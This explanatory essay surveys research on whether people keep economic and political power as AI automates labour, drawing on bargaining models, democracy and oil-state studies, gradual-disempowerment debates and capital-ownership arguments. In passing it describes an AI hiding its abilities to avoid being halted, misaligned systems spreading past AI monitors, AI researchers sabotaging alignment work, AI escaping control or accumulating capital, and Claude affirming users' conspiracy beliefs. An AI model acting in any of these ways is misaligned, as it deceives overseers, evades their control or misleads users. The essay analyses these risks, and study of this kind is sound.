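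Even an AI that depends on people completely might leave them worse off than before. If it has nearly all the bargaining power, it will pay them only enough to keep them working, or to match what they would have without a deal, whichever is more. Comparative advantage does not solve the problem, because it implies only that people add something to production, which may be less than they need.

People also have leverage if they can do damage when bargaining fails. Mohseni measures this damage as a fraction γ of the AI's maximum output. People can keep their old standard of living only if 1 − θ + γ is larger than the share of resources that provides it. In the example, an AI that no longer needs people at all would leave them a fifth of the resources only if they could destroy more than a fifth of its output. If output grows but the damage people can do does not, γ shrinks towards zero.

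Once people have neither kind of leverage, everything depends on whether the AI cares about them. Mohseni represents this by a weight α on the human payoff and 1 − α on the AI's own goal. If the AI has all the bargaining power, people keep their old standard only if

α > κ/(κ + m)

where κ is what the AI's goal gains from one more unit of resources, and m is what people gain from it at the share that restores their old standard. When s is 5, m is about 1.84. The AI must then give people a weight of 0.84 if κ is 10, and 0.998 if κ is 1,000. These numbers depend on the units for the two payoffs, but the trend towards 1 does not. It does require that κ keeps growing relative to m, which Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. If the AI's goal can be satisfied, or if resources become more useful to people as fast as they do to the AI, a lower weight is enough.

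The AI systems would also have to stay aligned. Suppose that aligned systems leave people 20 percent of the resources, misaligned ones leave nothing, and systems that keep more resources multiply faster. Misaligned systems then spread unless their expected loss from penalties is at least 20 percent of their resources. If monitors catch half of them and take 30 percent from each one caught, the expected loss is only 15 percent, so misaligned systems still spread. Taking 80 percent raises the expected loss to 40 percent, which is enough to stop them. But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, even this penalty works only while fewer than half of the systems are misaligned.

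Mohseni also finds that an AI that is becoming stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later. People may therefore want to halt its development while they still can, even when a binding promise would have made both sides better off. A capable AI that expects this has a reason to hide its abilities, whether or not it is aligned.

These results describe what follows if people lose their leverage, but the loss itself is an assumption. Mohseni assumes that AI depends less on people as it becomes more capable, and that the damage people can do shrinks relative to the AI's output. An AI that does not need people might still leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that mutualism would then end without making anyone worse off, but doubts that an AI with insatiable goals would leave land and energy to people if it could outbid them.

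Most of the model treats humanity as one bargainer, which overstates most people's bargaining power. If the AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement payoff. A small group that controlled the supply of chips could keep its leverage until the AI was almost independent. Everyone else would depend much sooner on the AI or that group caring about them.

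### Did people gain rights because they were useful?

Drago and Laine's argument relies on a historical claim, and the best-known theory behind it comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that elites accept democracy when they fear it less than they fear revolt. Industrialisation made elites fear democracy less. Voters can easily divide a landowner's estate, but a factory produces less if they break it up, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gained from public schooling. Industrialisation also made elites fear revolt more, because workers in cities could gather quickly, governments needed mass armies, and unrest did more damage to an economy with long supply chains.

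Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, argues that full automation would reverse most of these changes. Machines could suppress protests, while strikes and resistance to conscription would achieve nothing. Elites would no longer gain from an educated public, and they would have more to fear from voters who lived on welfare payments and wanted larger ones. Dictatorship was the normal form of government for most of the past five thousand years, and democracy has been common for about two hundred. Garfinkel saw about a four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now, if people and states still exist. The essay supports this with examples of long trends that reversed, such as the rise of witch-hunting in Europe, but it does not count how many lasted.

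One part of the theory, however, suggests that elites might still tolerate elections. Owners who can move their capital abroad have less to fear from voters, and Trammell and Patel expect automation to make capital more mobile. Elections could then take little from elites, so people would keep their votes but gain less from them.

The evidence is stronger for some parts of the theory than for others. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracies arose. Fear of revolt clearly influenced some leaders. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform, reportedly wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic, and von Knebel doubts that fear of overthrow was the main cause of democracy.

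There is better evidence that European countries extended the vote because they needed soldiers than because they needed educated workers. They passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments were asking people to risk their lives and pay higher taxes. Schooling takes decades to produce benefits, and all employers share them, so a single factory owner had little reason to give up power for it. If the need for soldiers is the better explanation, automating armies could threaten democracy as much as automating offices and factories.

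### What oil does to governments

Oil offers a partial test, because a government with enough oil money does not need to tax its people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross described several ways oil money could protect a dictator. The ruler can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for larger security forces. The economy can also grow without creating the educated, specialised workers who have bargaining power elsewhere.

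Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a scale from 0 for the least democratic to 10 for the most. He allowed for differences in income and religion, and for each country's score five years earlier. Oil exports worth 40 percent of a country's annual output were associated with a score about 1.4 points lower. But the link was no longer statistically significant when the analysis compared each country only with itself over time. Oil-exporting countries might therefore have been less democratic for some other lasting reason, such as their colonial history.

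Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They assembled data reaching back to 1800 and examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Greater resource wealth seemed to go with less democracy in only eight of these countries and with more democracy in 19. They saw no clear pattern in the other 26. They also found no resource curse in a statistical analysis of 163 countries.

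Andersen and Ross (*The Big Oil Change*, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts, and one study estimates that the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 worth per person a year. With the threshold at $500, the rate was five times as high.

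Haber and Menaldo were right that many oil states became more democratic. But Andersen and Ross argue that the pair missed oil's effect on democracy because they did not compare these states with countries without oil, most of which moved further towards democracy.

The measured effect is modest, however. Andersen and Ross estimate that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if oil's effect changed in 1980, or by 4.7 points if it changed in 1984. Oil explains only about 3 percent of the changes in democracy scores within oil-producing countries since then. Andersen and Ross think these figures understate the effect on dictatorships, because they also cover democracies, where other studies find no average effect.

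Other research on oil is also mixed. *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review by Ross (2013), found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. But *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites findings by Thad Dunning that dictatorships in Latin America were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the curse. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study in which countries that were fairly democratic before they found oil avoided the political damage that most others suffered. Drago and Laine suggest we will know the intelligence curse has begun when governments rely on taxes from AI companies as heavily as oil states rely on oil. But Norway gets about 30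 percent of its state revenue from oil, so heavy reliance alone is a poor warning sign.

If AI revenue affected politics the way oil revenue does, dictatorships would become harder to escape, while established democracies might survive. But oil revenue only frees a government from needing its people as taxpayers. The government still needs them as soldiers, police officers and officials, and it may need their taxes again if the oil runs out. AI that replaces labour could fill those jobs too, so the fact that Norway stayed democratic with oil wealth doesn't show that a democracy would survive such AI.

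### Power from the ability to do damage

Trammell and Patel reject the assumption that people must be useful to be powerful. They argue that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being necessary for production, and that many people could keep that ability after losing their jobs. They compare power to physical fitness. Work once kept people fit as a by-product, and when it stopped doing so, the solution was to go to the gym rather than return to farm work. Similarly, societies could find deliberate ways to share power once work no longer spreads it.

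The last row of the bargaining table illustrates their point. Workers whom the owners hardly need get 8, but they get 23 if they could do 30 of damage. Resource-rich dictatorships provide some real-world evidence. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned about $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers' policies reflect the threats they see to their own survival. Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion when he took power in 1970.

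Rulers may therefore pay for peace even when they do not need anyone's work. But those rulers relied on human soldiers, who could lose or change sides. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a robotic army would make revolts much easier to suppress. If automated defences cut the damage workers could do in the table from 30 to 2, workers would get 9, hardly more than if they could do no damage. Ordinary weapons may already be too weak to remove a ruler. Von Knebel notes that Libyans owned about 15 guns per hundred people under Muammar Gaddafi, and it still took NATO air power to remove him.

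AI might instead put far more dangerous weapons within reach, such as engineered viruses. These would give people leverage only if the threat to use them were believable, and a virus could kill whoever released it. Most people would want their government to keep such weapons away from everyone. Trammell and Patel hope for a milder form of power, enough to demand a say in laws and in how society allocates resources, but they do not describe an institution that would provide it. Their reply shows that people who are economically useless could still have power, but it gives little reason to expect that most people would have it.

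### Votes, rights and slow-changing institutions

Retired people show that voters can have influence without working. They produce little for the market, yet few democratic governments dare to cut their pensions. Drago and Laine themselves count votes among the reasons the powerful care about people, and automating people's work does not take away their votes.

Voters might even find it easier to redistribute income. Trammell and Patel point out that a government would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and that the public regards income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, also expects that growth and the ability of democratic governments to respond may soften the harm AI does in advanced democracies.

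Most people cannot rely on votes to protect them, since only about 13 percent of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy, as Laine noted. Even there, a vote matters only if officials, judges, police officers and soldiers act on the result. A leader who wants to ignore an election today needs many of them to cooperate. If AI systems replaced these people, whether the result was carried out would depend on whom those systems obeyed. Mohseni answers those who would rely on law by arguing that, under binding institutions, the question becomes whether the enforcers are aligned.

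Institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. The need for mass armies had helped to extend voting rights, but neither Britain nor the United States took away anyone's vote after they stopped calling up conscripts, in 1960 and 1973 respectively. Both still needed people as workers and taxpayers, so this only partly tests whether people would keep their rights if they were not needed. Oil also affects politics slowly. Andersen and Ross found that its effect on democracy was almost five times as large over five years as over one.

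Slow change would give people time to notice and resist a loss of influence, provided that AI did not develop faster than they could respond. But decline can be hard to stop once it starts. According to a study that von Knebel cites, only about a fifth of democracies that begin to turn authoritarian avoid breaking down. Laine advises securing guarantees while people still have leverage. Mohseni agrees, but warns that these would have to bind AI systems that might later outthink whoever enforces the guarantees.

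## Could humanity lose its influence without anyone taking it?

When people lose leverage, an employer, a ruler or an AI system with its own goals may gain it. People could also lose influence that nobody else gains. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how this could happen through ordinary business and political decisions, without a coup or a rebellion by machines. They first released the argument in January 2025 under the title *Gradual Disempowerment*. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from an organisation that gives career advice, lists their six claims:

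1. Economies, governments and other large systems roughly serve human interests.
2. Votes and consumer spending help to keep them doing so, and so does their reliance on human work and thought.
3. Systems that rely less on people and more on AI will serve people less well.
4. AI may win key roles partly because it pursues the goals it receives more ruthlessly, which could make the systems serve people even less.
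5. If one system stops serving people, others become more likely to follow.
6. People could therefore lose their influence, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

The claim that these systems roughly serve people is modest. They also produce wars and pollution, but over time people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived.

### Choosing and being needed

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, choose what to buy or join a campaign. They also have influence because institutions cannot run without them. A company that wants to hide a safety defect needs engineers to write the reports and managers to sign them, and any of them might refuse or tell a journalist, although nobody designed this as a safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues call voting and consumer choice "explicit" control, and use "implicit" alignment for the way a system comes to fit people's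 preferences because it depends on their participation. Automation can remove the influence people have from being needed, even if their formal rights stay the same.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks whether a government needs people matters more than whether humans run it. He told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that a machine government would not scare him much if it still needed people, and that a human government that didn't need him would scare him much more. But being needed guarantees people little, as his own example of North Korea shows. The state has to feed its farmers and soldiers, yet they have almost no say in how it treats them.

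### The economy

Duvenaud accepts that comparative advantage could in principle leave people with some paid work. But employing someone has costs beyond the wage. Few firms would hire twelve-year-olds at a dollar an hour, even if it were legal, because supervising them would take more effort than their work was worth. Once factories and offices run at machine speed, adults could be in the same position. Even in a society that loved human surgeons, choosing one over a better machine would look reckless.

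Consumer spending could lose its influence even if it did not fall. Suppose a steel industry sells 100 units, 60 to households and 40 to other firms. If AI-run firms come to buy 5,940 units while households still buy 60, the household share drops from 60 percent to 1 percent. Steelmakers would then have little reason to care what households want.

Tom Davidson, known for his work on AI-enabled coups, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that this matters only if the firms' purchases do not ultimately serve human customers. If people own the firms and receive the profits, the economy makes computer chips only as a means to something people want. His argument depends on human owners keeping their share and being able to direct how firms use it. A commenter on his notes pointed out that AI systems might blur the line between spending that helps production and spending on their own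 ends, which would also make such spending hard to tax.

### Culture

In the past, groups with ruinous customs tended to shrink or to copy their neighbours. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex. This check on harmful customs has weakened, because rich societies can survive them and a single global culture has fewer rivals. AI could weaken it further. Ideas have always needed living, working people to carry them, but AI systems could pass ideas to one another, including ones that are bad for people. Davidson, who disputes much of the paper, thinks this is a great point.

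AI systems would also produce much of what people watch and read. Makers of clickbait know it wastes viewers' time, and many viewers regret watching it, but educational videos get fewer views. Giving every producer an obedient AI would not solve this problem, because they would still compete for the same attention.

Davidson replied that people would remain the customers. Those who fell for addictive content would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing. Kulveit answered that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely forms them. He gave the example of anonymous political Twitter accounts run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no money. He believes these accounts influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people running them. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems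 that produce culture, so humans would still control what shapes preferences.

If influence is as cheap as Kulveit's example suggests, people who want to defend human interests can afford it too. Another participant in the discussion imagined groups favouring humans paying for only 1 percent of AI-made content. Those groups might still make their content about as engaging as the other 99 percent, and people could then choose whichever they preferred.

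### The state, and how pressure spreads

Governments would at first serve voters better with AI advisers, in Duvenaud's view. Later, politicians might simply pass on what the advisers produced.

Formal authority can survive the loss of real power. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax office, which is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had a large say in customs duties and could spend the proceeds, but the king today has almost no say in either. A critic in the discussion objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, its allies overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. The tax office example therefore doesn't show that power can be lost without force.

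Changes in one system can spread to the others. Companies that profit from AI can pay lobbyists to prevent regulation, and people who work with AI may come to believe that handing decisions to it is right as well as convenient. Voters who believe this will elect governments that hand over more. Davidson asked why the systems would not correct one another, since they all start out serving people reasonably well. A co-author replied that they could just as easily go wrong together, and worried most about the spread of the idea that people should give AI as much power as possible, as fast as possible. Links between the systems would strengthen good changes as well as bad ones, so the argument also needs a reason to expect bad ones.

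### Why each adopter gains

Competition gives people a reason to rely on AI. The first bank to let AI trade on its behalf makes money, and the first politician with a good AI adviser wins votes. Neither feels any loss of power, and their success encourages rivals to do the same.

A simple example shows how everyone can still lose. Suppose each of 100 firms gains 5 by handing a decision to AI. If all of them do it, people's loss of influence costs the owners of each firm 10. A single firm causes only a hundredth of that loss, so its owners gain 5 and lose 0.1 by delegating. Every firm therefore delegates, and the owners of each end up 5 worse off. With n firms, a gain of g and a total cost to each firm's owners of C, delegating hurts them all but still pays for each one alone if

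C/n < g < C

With only two firms, C/n is 5, and a firm no longer benefits from delegating. Fewer competitors therefore make restraint easier, but only if the harm falls on the owners. If it falls on workers or voters instead, two firms may delegate as readily as a hundred.

### One firm, step by step

Imagine a furniture maker that hands over its decisions one at a time.

| Decision the AI takes over | Influence that people lose | Who gains it |
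|---|---|---|
| Which timber to buy | Buyers can no longer refuse a supplier they distrust | Managers, who write the AI's instructions |
| Whom to hire, and when to use AI instead | Recruiters lose their say, and workers can no longer threaten to leave | Managers and owners, and perhaps the company that supplies the AI |
| What to invest in | Directors can overrule the AI only at a high cost | Possibly nobody |

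When the firm automates purchasing and hiring, power moves from some people to others, but when it automates investment, people can lose power without anyone else gaining it. Suppose the AI recommends that the firm stop making chairs and start making racks for data centres. The directors would rather make chairs, but the AI's plans have earned more than theirs for years. If they overrule it, the share price will fall and lenders will turn to rivals that follow their own AI systems, so the directors give in. The AI followed its instructions to maximise the return and did not seek control. The shareholders receive larger dividends but have no more say than before, and people who want chairs have lost a supplier.

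Markets already punish directors who ignore profit, but today's firms also need employees and mostly sell, directly or indirectly, to households. The example also assumes fierce competition. A family that owned the whole firm and had no debts could keep making chairs and accept a lower income.

### Would good advice be enough?

Davidson's main objection is that powerful people would foresee the danger. If AI is aligned, the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies could ask truthful advisers far cleverer than any human. These people are few and deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. The process would also be slow enough to study as it happened, whereas a coup might leave no time to respond. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power after researchers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme power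 concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Duvenaud calls such advisers the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts that advice is enough. People can see a war coming and still fail to prevent it, and companies grow more bureaucratic even though everyone recognises the pattern. Most people also might not get fully loyal advisers. A government is unlikely to allow AI that could organise an effective movement against it, so it might keep the obedient systems for itself and give civilians restricted ones.

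A co-author added that leaders already appoint bad advisers and listen to them. Even well-advised leaders may struggle to agree, because there is often no obviously right way to divide the gains from cooperation. Davidson found a further obstacle when he tried to make the strongest case for the paper. Two countries that want a binding agreement must each check that the other's AI will keep to it. Each must therefore let a foreign AI inspect its training data and code, which neither will permit until it has checked that AI.

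AI might eventually make such agreements much easier. Duvenaud therefore sees a race between people's growing ability to coordinate and their shrinking influence. He compares humanity to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. A city with a single government could decide to protect the forest, but if nobody is in charge, each new neighbour has a reason to take a little more of it.

The objection is strongest against outcomes in which everyone dies or becomes destitute, because leaders would want to prevent those for their own sake. It is weaker if people stay comfortable while AI systems use most resources for purposes no human cares about, since, as Davidson himself notes, selfish motives to resist would then be weak.

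### Does the drift need misaligned AI after all?

Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks the drift could happen even if AI did what its developers wanted and approved, and handled conflicts between their wishes without serious errors. He agrees that it would not happen if AI did what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Davidson replied that even if AI were aligned only in the first sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. Both could be right, since the drift could be possible but less likely than other dangers.

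Kulveit also asks whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it serves the state as an institution, officials might do little more than approve its decisions. If it obeys the president personally, the country could become a dictatorship, which citizens and much of the state would resist. Davidson asks why officials would not foresee the first outcome and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. An answer would have to explain why an institution's real goals differ from its official ones.

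Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Companies could assign millions of AI researchers to the problem, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person. These researchers would probably solve it if they were honest. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be power-seeking AI, which is a more familiar worry.

A co-author answers that a solution might exist and still go unused. If aligned AI costs more or performs worse, competition could push people towards less aligned systems. This is plausible, but the co-author thereby concedes part of Davidson's point, because the AI systems in use would then be misaligned. The paper adds a reason why people might knowingly choose such systems.

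In the most convincing version Davidson could construct, about twenty companies build advanced AI and hundreds more adapt it for customers. To keep up, people must use AI systems that give them a little of what they want and divert more than 99 percent of resources to the systems' own aims. People then adopt beliefs that excuse the arrangement, and they avoid AI that would tell them the truth. Davidson found this story more persuasive than he had expected but still thought such large cultural changes unlikely. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by contrast, Mowshowitz treats this gradual loss of influence as the default outcome unless something more dramatic goes wrong first, even when AI is aligned to its user and developer.

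### Would people simply stop it?

People have often fought technologies that threatened them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens humanity's loss of influence but none that slows it. He cites the English textile workers known as Luddites, who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the rioters who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Film and television writers in the United States went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did.

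Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese state controls companies more tightly, so the same technology could spread at different speeds and with different results. This is a reason to doubt that humanity would lose influence in the same way everywhere. But a country that restrains its firms still has to trade and compete with countries that do not.

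Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers often achieved little that lasted, and he does not predict a calm correction. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could split societies into those who depend on the industry and those it has pushed aside, and that conflict between them could cause a sudden break before the technology itself does. If he is right, a smooth decline in human influence is less likely, but people could still lose it.

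Voters might also find that no party can deliver what they ask for. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to keep humans in charge and then discover that slowing automation would cost too much. He notes that nobody held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons.

Duvenaud expects people's ties to the state to weaken slowly, perhaps until machines do much of an army's work, and a coup or some other rapid seizure of power to follow. He thinks this is more likely than a wholly gradual loss of influence. The paper was meant to show that people could lose control even without such a seizure. If his forecast is right, gradual disempowerment matters mainly because it would make seizing power easier.

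### What people hand over to AI today

Researchers have begun to measure how AI assistants affect the judgement of individual users. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, including Duvenaud and Douglas, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with moral judgements that were not their own, or with actions that did not fit their values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated this risk in the rest from "none" to "severe".

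Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would produce 76,000 such cases. In some of the cases found, Claude told users that they were right about elaborate conspiracies against them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that people sent word for word, and some later regretted it.

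Signs of actual harm were rarer still. Sharma and colleagues found evidence in 0.048 percent of conversations that users had acted on distorted beliefs, and in 0.018 percent that they had acted against their own values. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of all use. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who gave ratings could explain this. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favorably than average. This fits the worry that companies competing to please users could make AI worse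 for those users.

More than 95 percent of the AI model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a weak test because on a four-level scale, two random ratings would be that close 62.5 percent of the time. The researchers could also see only single conversations, so they could not track how a person changed over months.

The study's definition of disempowerment limits what the study can show about humanity's position. Under that definition, even a prisoner can be empowered, as long as they understand their situation and act on their own values, so everyone in a world run by AI could count as fully empowered. Sharma and colleagues do suggest a link between individual disempowerment and humanity's loss of influence. In their account, people with AI assistants will compete with people who have none before AI competes with people on its own. If the assisted teams win but their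 work reflects human values less well, important institutions could drift away from those values while people still appear to run them.

Programming provides the best data on how much freedom people give AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. According to Anthropic figures quoted by CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that many had moved from checking every step to watching for problems. On the hardest tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

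The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic concluded its models could have handled more autonomy than people gave them. Use has since grown quickly. In a 2026 report on coding agents, Anthropic said that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub showing signs of these agents had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users averaged 20 hours a week with the tool.

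These figures measure how much work people delegate, but not whether they could take it back. A programmer who approves everything an agent does may still be able to stop it without losing anything. Another may read every line and still have to accept the work because a rival would. To test Kulveit and colleagues' argument, researchers would need to know how much an organisation loses by overruling its AI, and whether that loss is growing. Session counts also don't measure how much money agents spend on their own judgement.

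*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 situations at work and in daily life. Many were happy for AI to do much of a task, but they wanted to supervise it or make the final decision. They were more willing to delegate when they trusted the AI or expected to save money, and less willing when they feared losing a source of personal fulfilment. The survey recorded preferences, so it does not test the argument for gradual disempowerment, which is about what people do when keeping control puts them at a disadvantage.

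Evidence about institutions is scarcer, and most of it comes from single cases. Albania has appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, by one of Kulveit's co-authors, reports that Diella began as a chatbot for public services and that the government hoped to reduce corruption by giving it a growing role in public purchasing. If this worked, citizens would get honest contracts, and officials would lose a power that some had abused. People can therefore benefit from a loss of human discretion, at least while a government they elected can still remove the system.

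The same roundup reports that OpenAI and the investment firm a16z were putting $100 million into lobbying. Its author had often used lobbying by AI systems as an example of how economic power could turn into political power. Here, people were lobbying to protect their investments, and the author expects gradual disempowerment to begin in much the same way.

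## Would owning the AI economy keep people in charge of it?

As long as people own the machines, the income from automated production goes to people, and the main question is how they divide it. Trammell and Patel try to answer that question in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. If people stop being the owners, or can no longer direct what they own, inequality among them matters less, because they are dividing a shrinking share of the economy. The sharpest criticism of the essay was about its assumption that people will keep owning and directing the machines.

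### The premises behind the forecast

Zvi Mowshowitz, who listed the forecast's unstated premises, says extreme inequality follows from them by basic maths, but he doubts the premises would hold. He expects that once AI does all the work, the best returns will go to AI systems instructed to seek them. He finds it funny that Trammell and Patel expect charitable trusts to own a growing share of capital but do not consider that AI systems might do so too.

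The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that the essay treats human property law like a law of physics. He compared relying on property law for protection against superintelligent AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Jan Kulveit commented under the essay that the human share of capital would more likely fall to roughly zero.

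The technology analyst Ben Thompson is much more optimistic about people's prospects, but he has the same doubt. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he finds it odd to assume that AI could become so capable and still be controlled by humans and governed by the property laws of 2025. He thinks AI escaping control is more realistic. He also expects ideas about property to change a good deal if AI makes everything abundant, so today's rules might not last even if people stay in charge.

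Trammell and Patel wrote that their aim was "just to explore what follows" if Piketty's model is right and AI eventually makes capital the source of growth. This answers part of the criticism, since a conditional argument can be sound even if its conditions are never met. But in their subtitle they also predict that Piketty is "probably right about the future", and that prediction is only as likely to be true as its premises.

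Patel later raised the problem himself in a 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas. He suggested that firms and AI systems that keep growing will become more common, even if AI never turns against people. Trammell replied that if some people never tire of accumulating capital, they will save more and eventually have most of the wealth. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that never stops accumulating capital.

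People could then lose most of their share without any theft or change in the law. Suppose an AI-run trust starts with 1 percent of all wealth, earns 20 percent a year and spends nothing. People earn the same return but spend half of it, so their wealth grows by 10 percent a year. After 53 years the trust holds half of all wealth. People are about 156 times as rich as when they started, and they could have kept their share by spending less.

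### The landowners who lost their place

Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), compares humanity's position with that of Europe's landed aristocracy. Landowners entered the industrial revolution with most of the capital and control of politics. Within one or two centuries they had become minor players, in many countries peacefully. People who hope to live off an AI economy would be a similar class, drawing rent from work others do. Millidge gives five reasons why owning capital might not protect them.

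Capital changes form over time. Land was once the main kind of wealth, but factories and railways earned far more and could expand much faster. People who own today's capital might not own whatever becomes valuable next, which could be computing power, AI systems or something nobody has thought of yet.

Millidge next argues that owners can't fully avoid this by buying a little of everything, as an index fund does, because no fund covers the whole economy. Most growth in a new sector comes from new firms, and even today nobody can buy a share of every startup. Many of these firms also fund their growth from their own profits, so outsiders may never get a chance to invest. Patel had the same worry about giving everyone a portfolio of shares. He said Anthropic might become worthless while some random robotics company takes over.

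Owners also find it hard to collect all the income their property makes possible. Suppose someone rents out computing power to three AI businesses, which could make 100, 60 and 30 from an hour of it. If the owner has to charge them all the same price, the best price is 60. Two businesses pay it, and the more productive one keeps 40. To collect the full 190, the owner would have to know what each business could make and charge it that amount. According to Millidge, medieval landlords came close to this because they knew roughly what a field would yield. Nobody knows this about a new industry, so some of the gains go to whoever runs the businesses.

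Millidge's fourth reason, which he supports with the most arithmetic, is that small losses of this kind add up as the economy grows. His last is that people could lose practical control long before they lose ownership. Shareholders usually have little say in how a company operates, because managers know more about it and have more reason to pay attention. AI managers would widen this gap, since they could think faster than the owners and coordinate better with each other. In a footnote, Trammell and Patel describe a milder version in which a state owns all capital and AI entrepreneurs compete with one another. People would vote, receive cash and choose what to buy, but make no decisions about production.

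### Is the comparison a good one?

The history shows that a ruling class can own most of an economy and still lose its position. But the industrialists who overtook the landowners were people too, and the law let them keep what they earned. Wealth moved from some people to others, never to the steam engines, so people still owned all of it.

For humanity to lose its place as the landowners did, AI systems would have to keep some of what they earn. Trammell and Patel assume that they won't, so if an AI system founds a company, the profits go to whoever owns the AI. Under that assumption, Millidge's points about new forms of capital and missed investments imply only that some people will overtake others. In the computing example, the 40 would go to the AI business's human owner.

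Owners might also invest better than the landowners did. Trammell and Patel expect that AI will eventually give equally good investment advice to everyone with the same budget. That would help owners move their money out of declining industries, as long as the advice is honest and the new firms are willing to sell shares.

Millidge's comparison also leaves out other causes of the aristocracy's decline. Piketty credits taxes and the spread of voting rights with much of the later fall in inequality, and both could have weakened landowners even if their investments had done well. Millidge observes that aristocrats kept more control in countries that stayed poor. Powerful landowners may have held those countries back, or they may have kept control because no industrialists arose to replace them. Only the first explanation implies that a country that protects its existing owners will fall behind.

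His argument about control applies even if humans own all of the AI, because it concerns what owners can find out and change.

### How fast a small leak adds up

Millidge's example starts with people owning everything. In each round of growth, 1 percent of their share leaks to AI systems. If the leak is a fraction ℓ of the human share, then after n rounds

human share = (1 − ℓ)ⁿ

If people's share of the economy shrinks by 1 percent each round, half of it is left after 69 rounds and a tenth after 230. People can still get much richer, because in a round in which the economy doubles, their wealth grows by a factor of 2 × 0.99, or 1.98.

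| Leak per round | Rounds until people hold half or less | Rounds until they hold a tenth or less | Human wealth when the economy doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | × 1.98 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | × 1.8 |
| 30% | 2 | 7 | × 1.4 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 | × 1 |

A 1 percent leak per round is less alarming than it sounds if the economy doubles each round. After ten doublings, the economy would be 1,024 times its original size, and people would still hold 90 percent of it. Their share would not fall to half until the economy was about 590 billion billion times its original size. The argument becomes worrying if the leak is much larger or if the economy grows little in each round.

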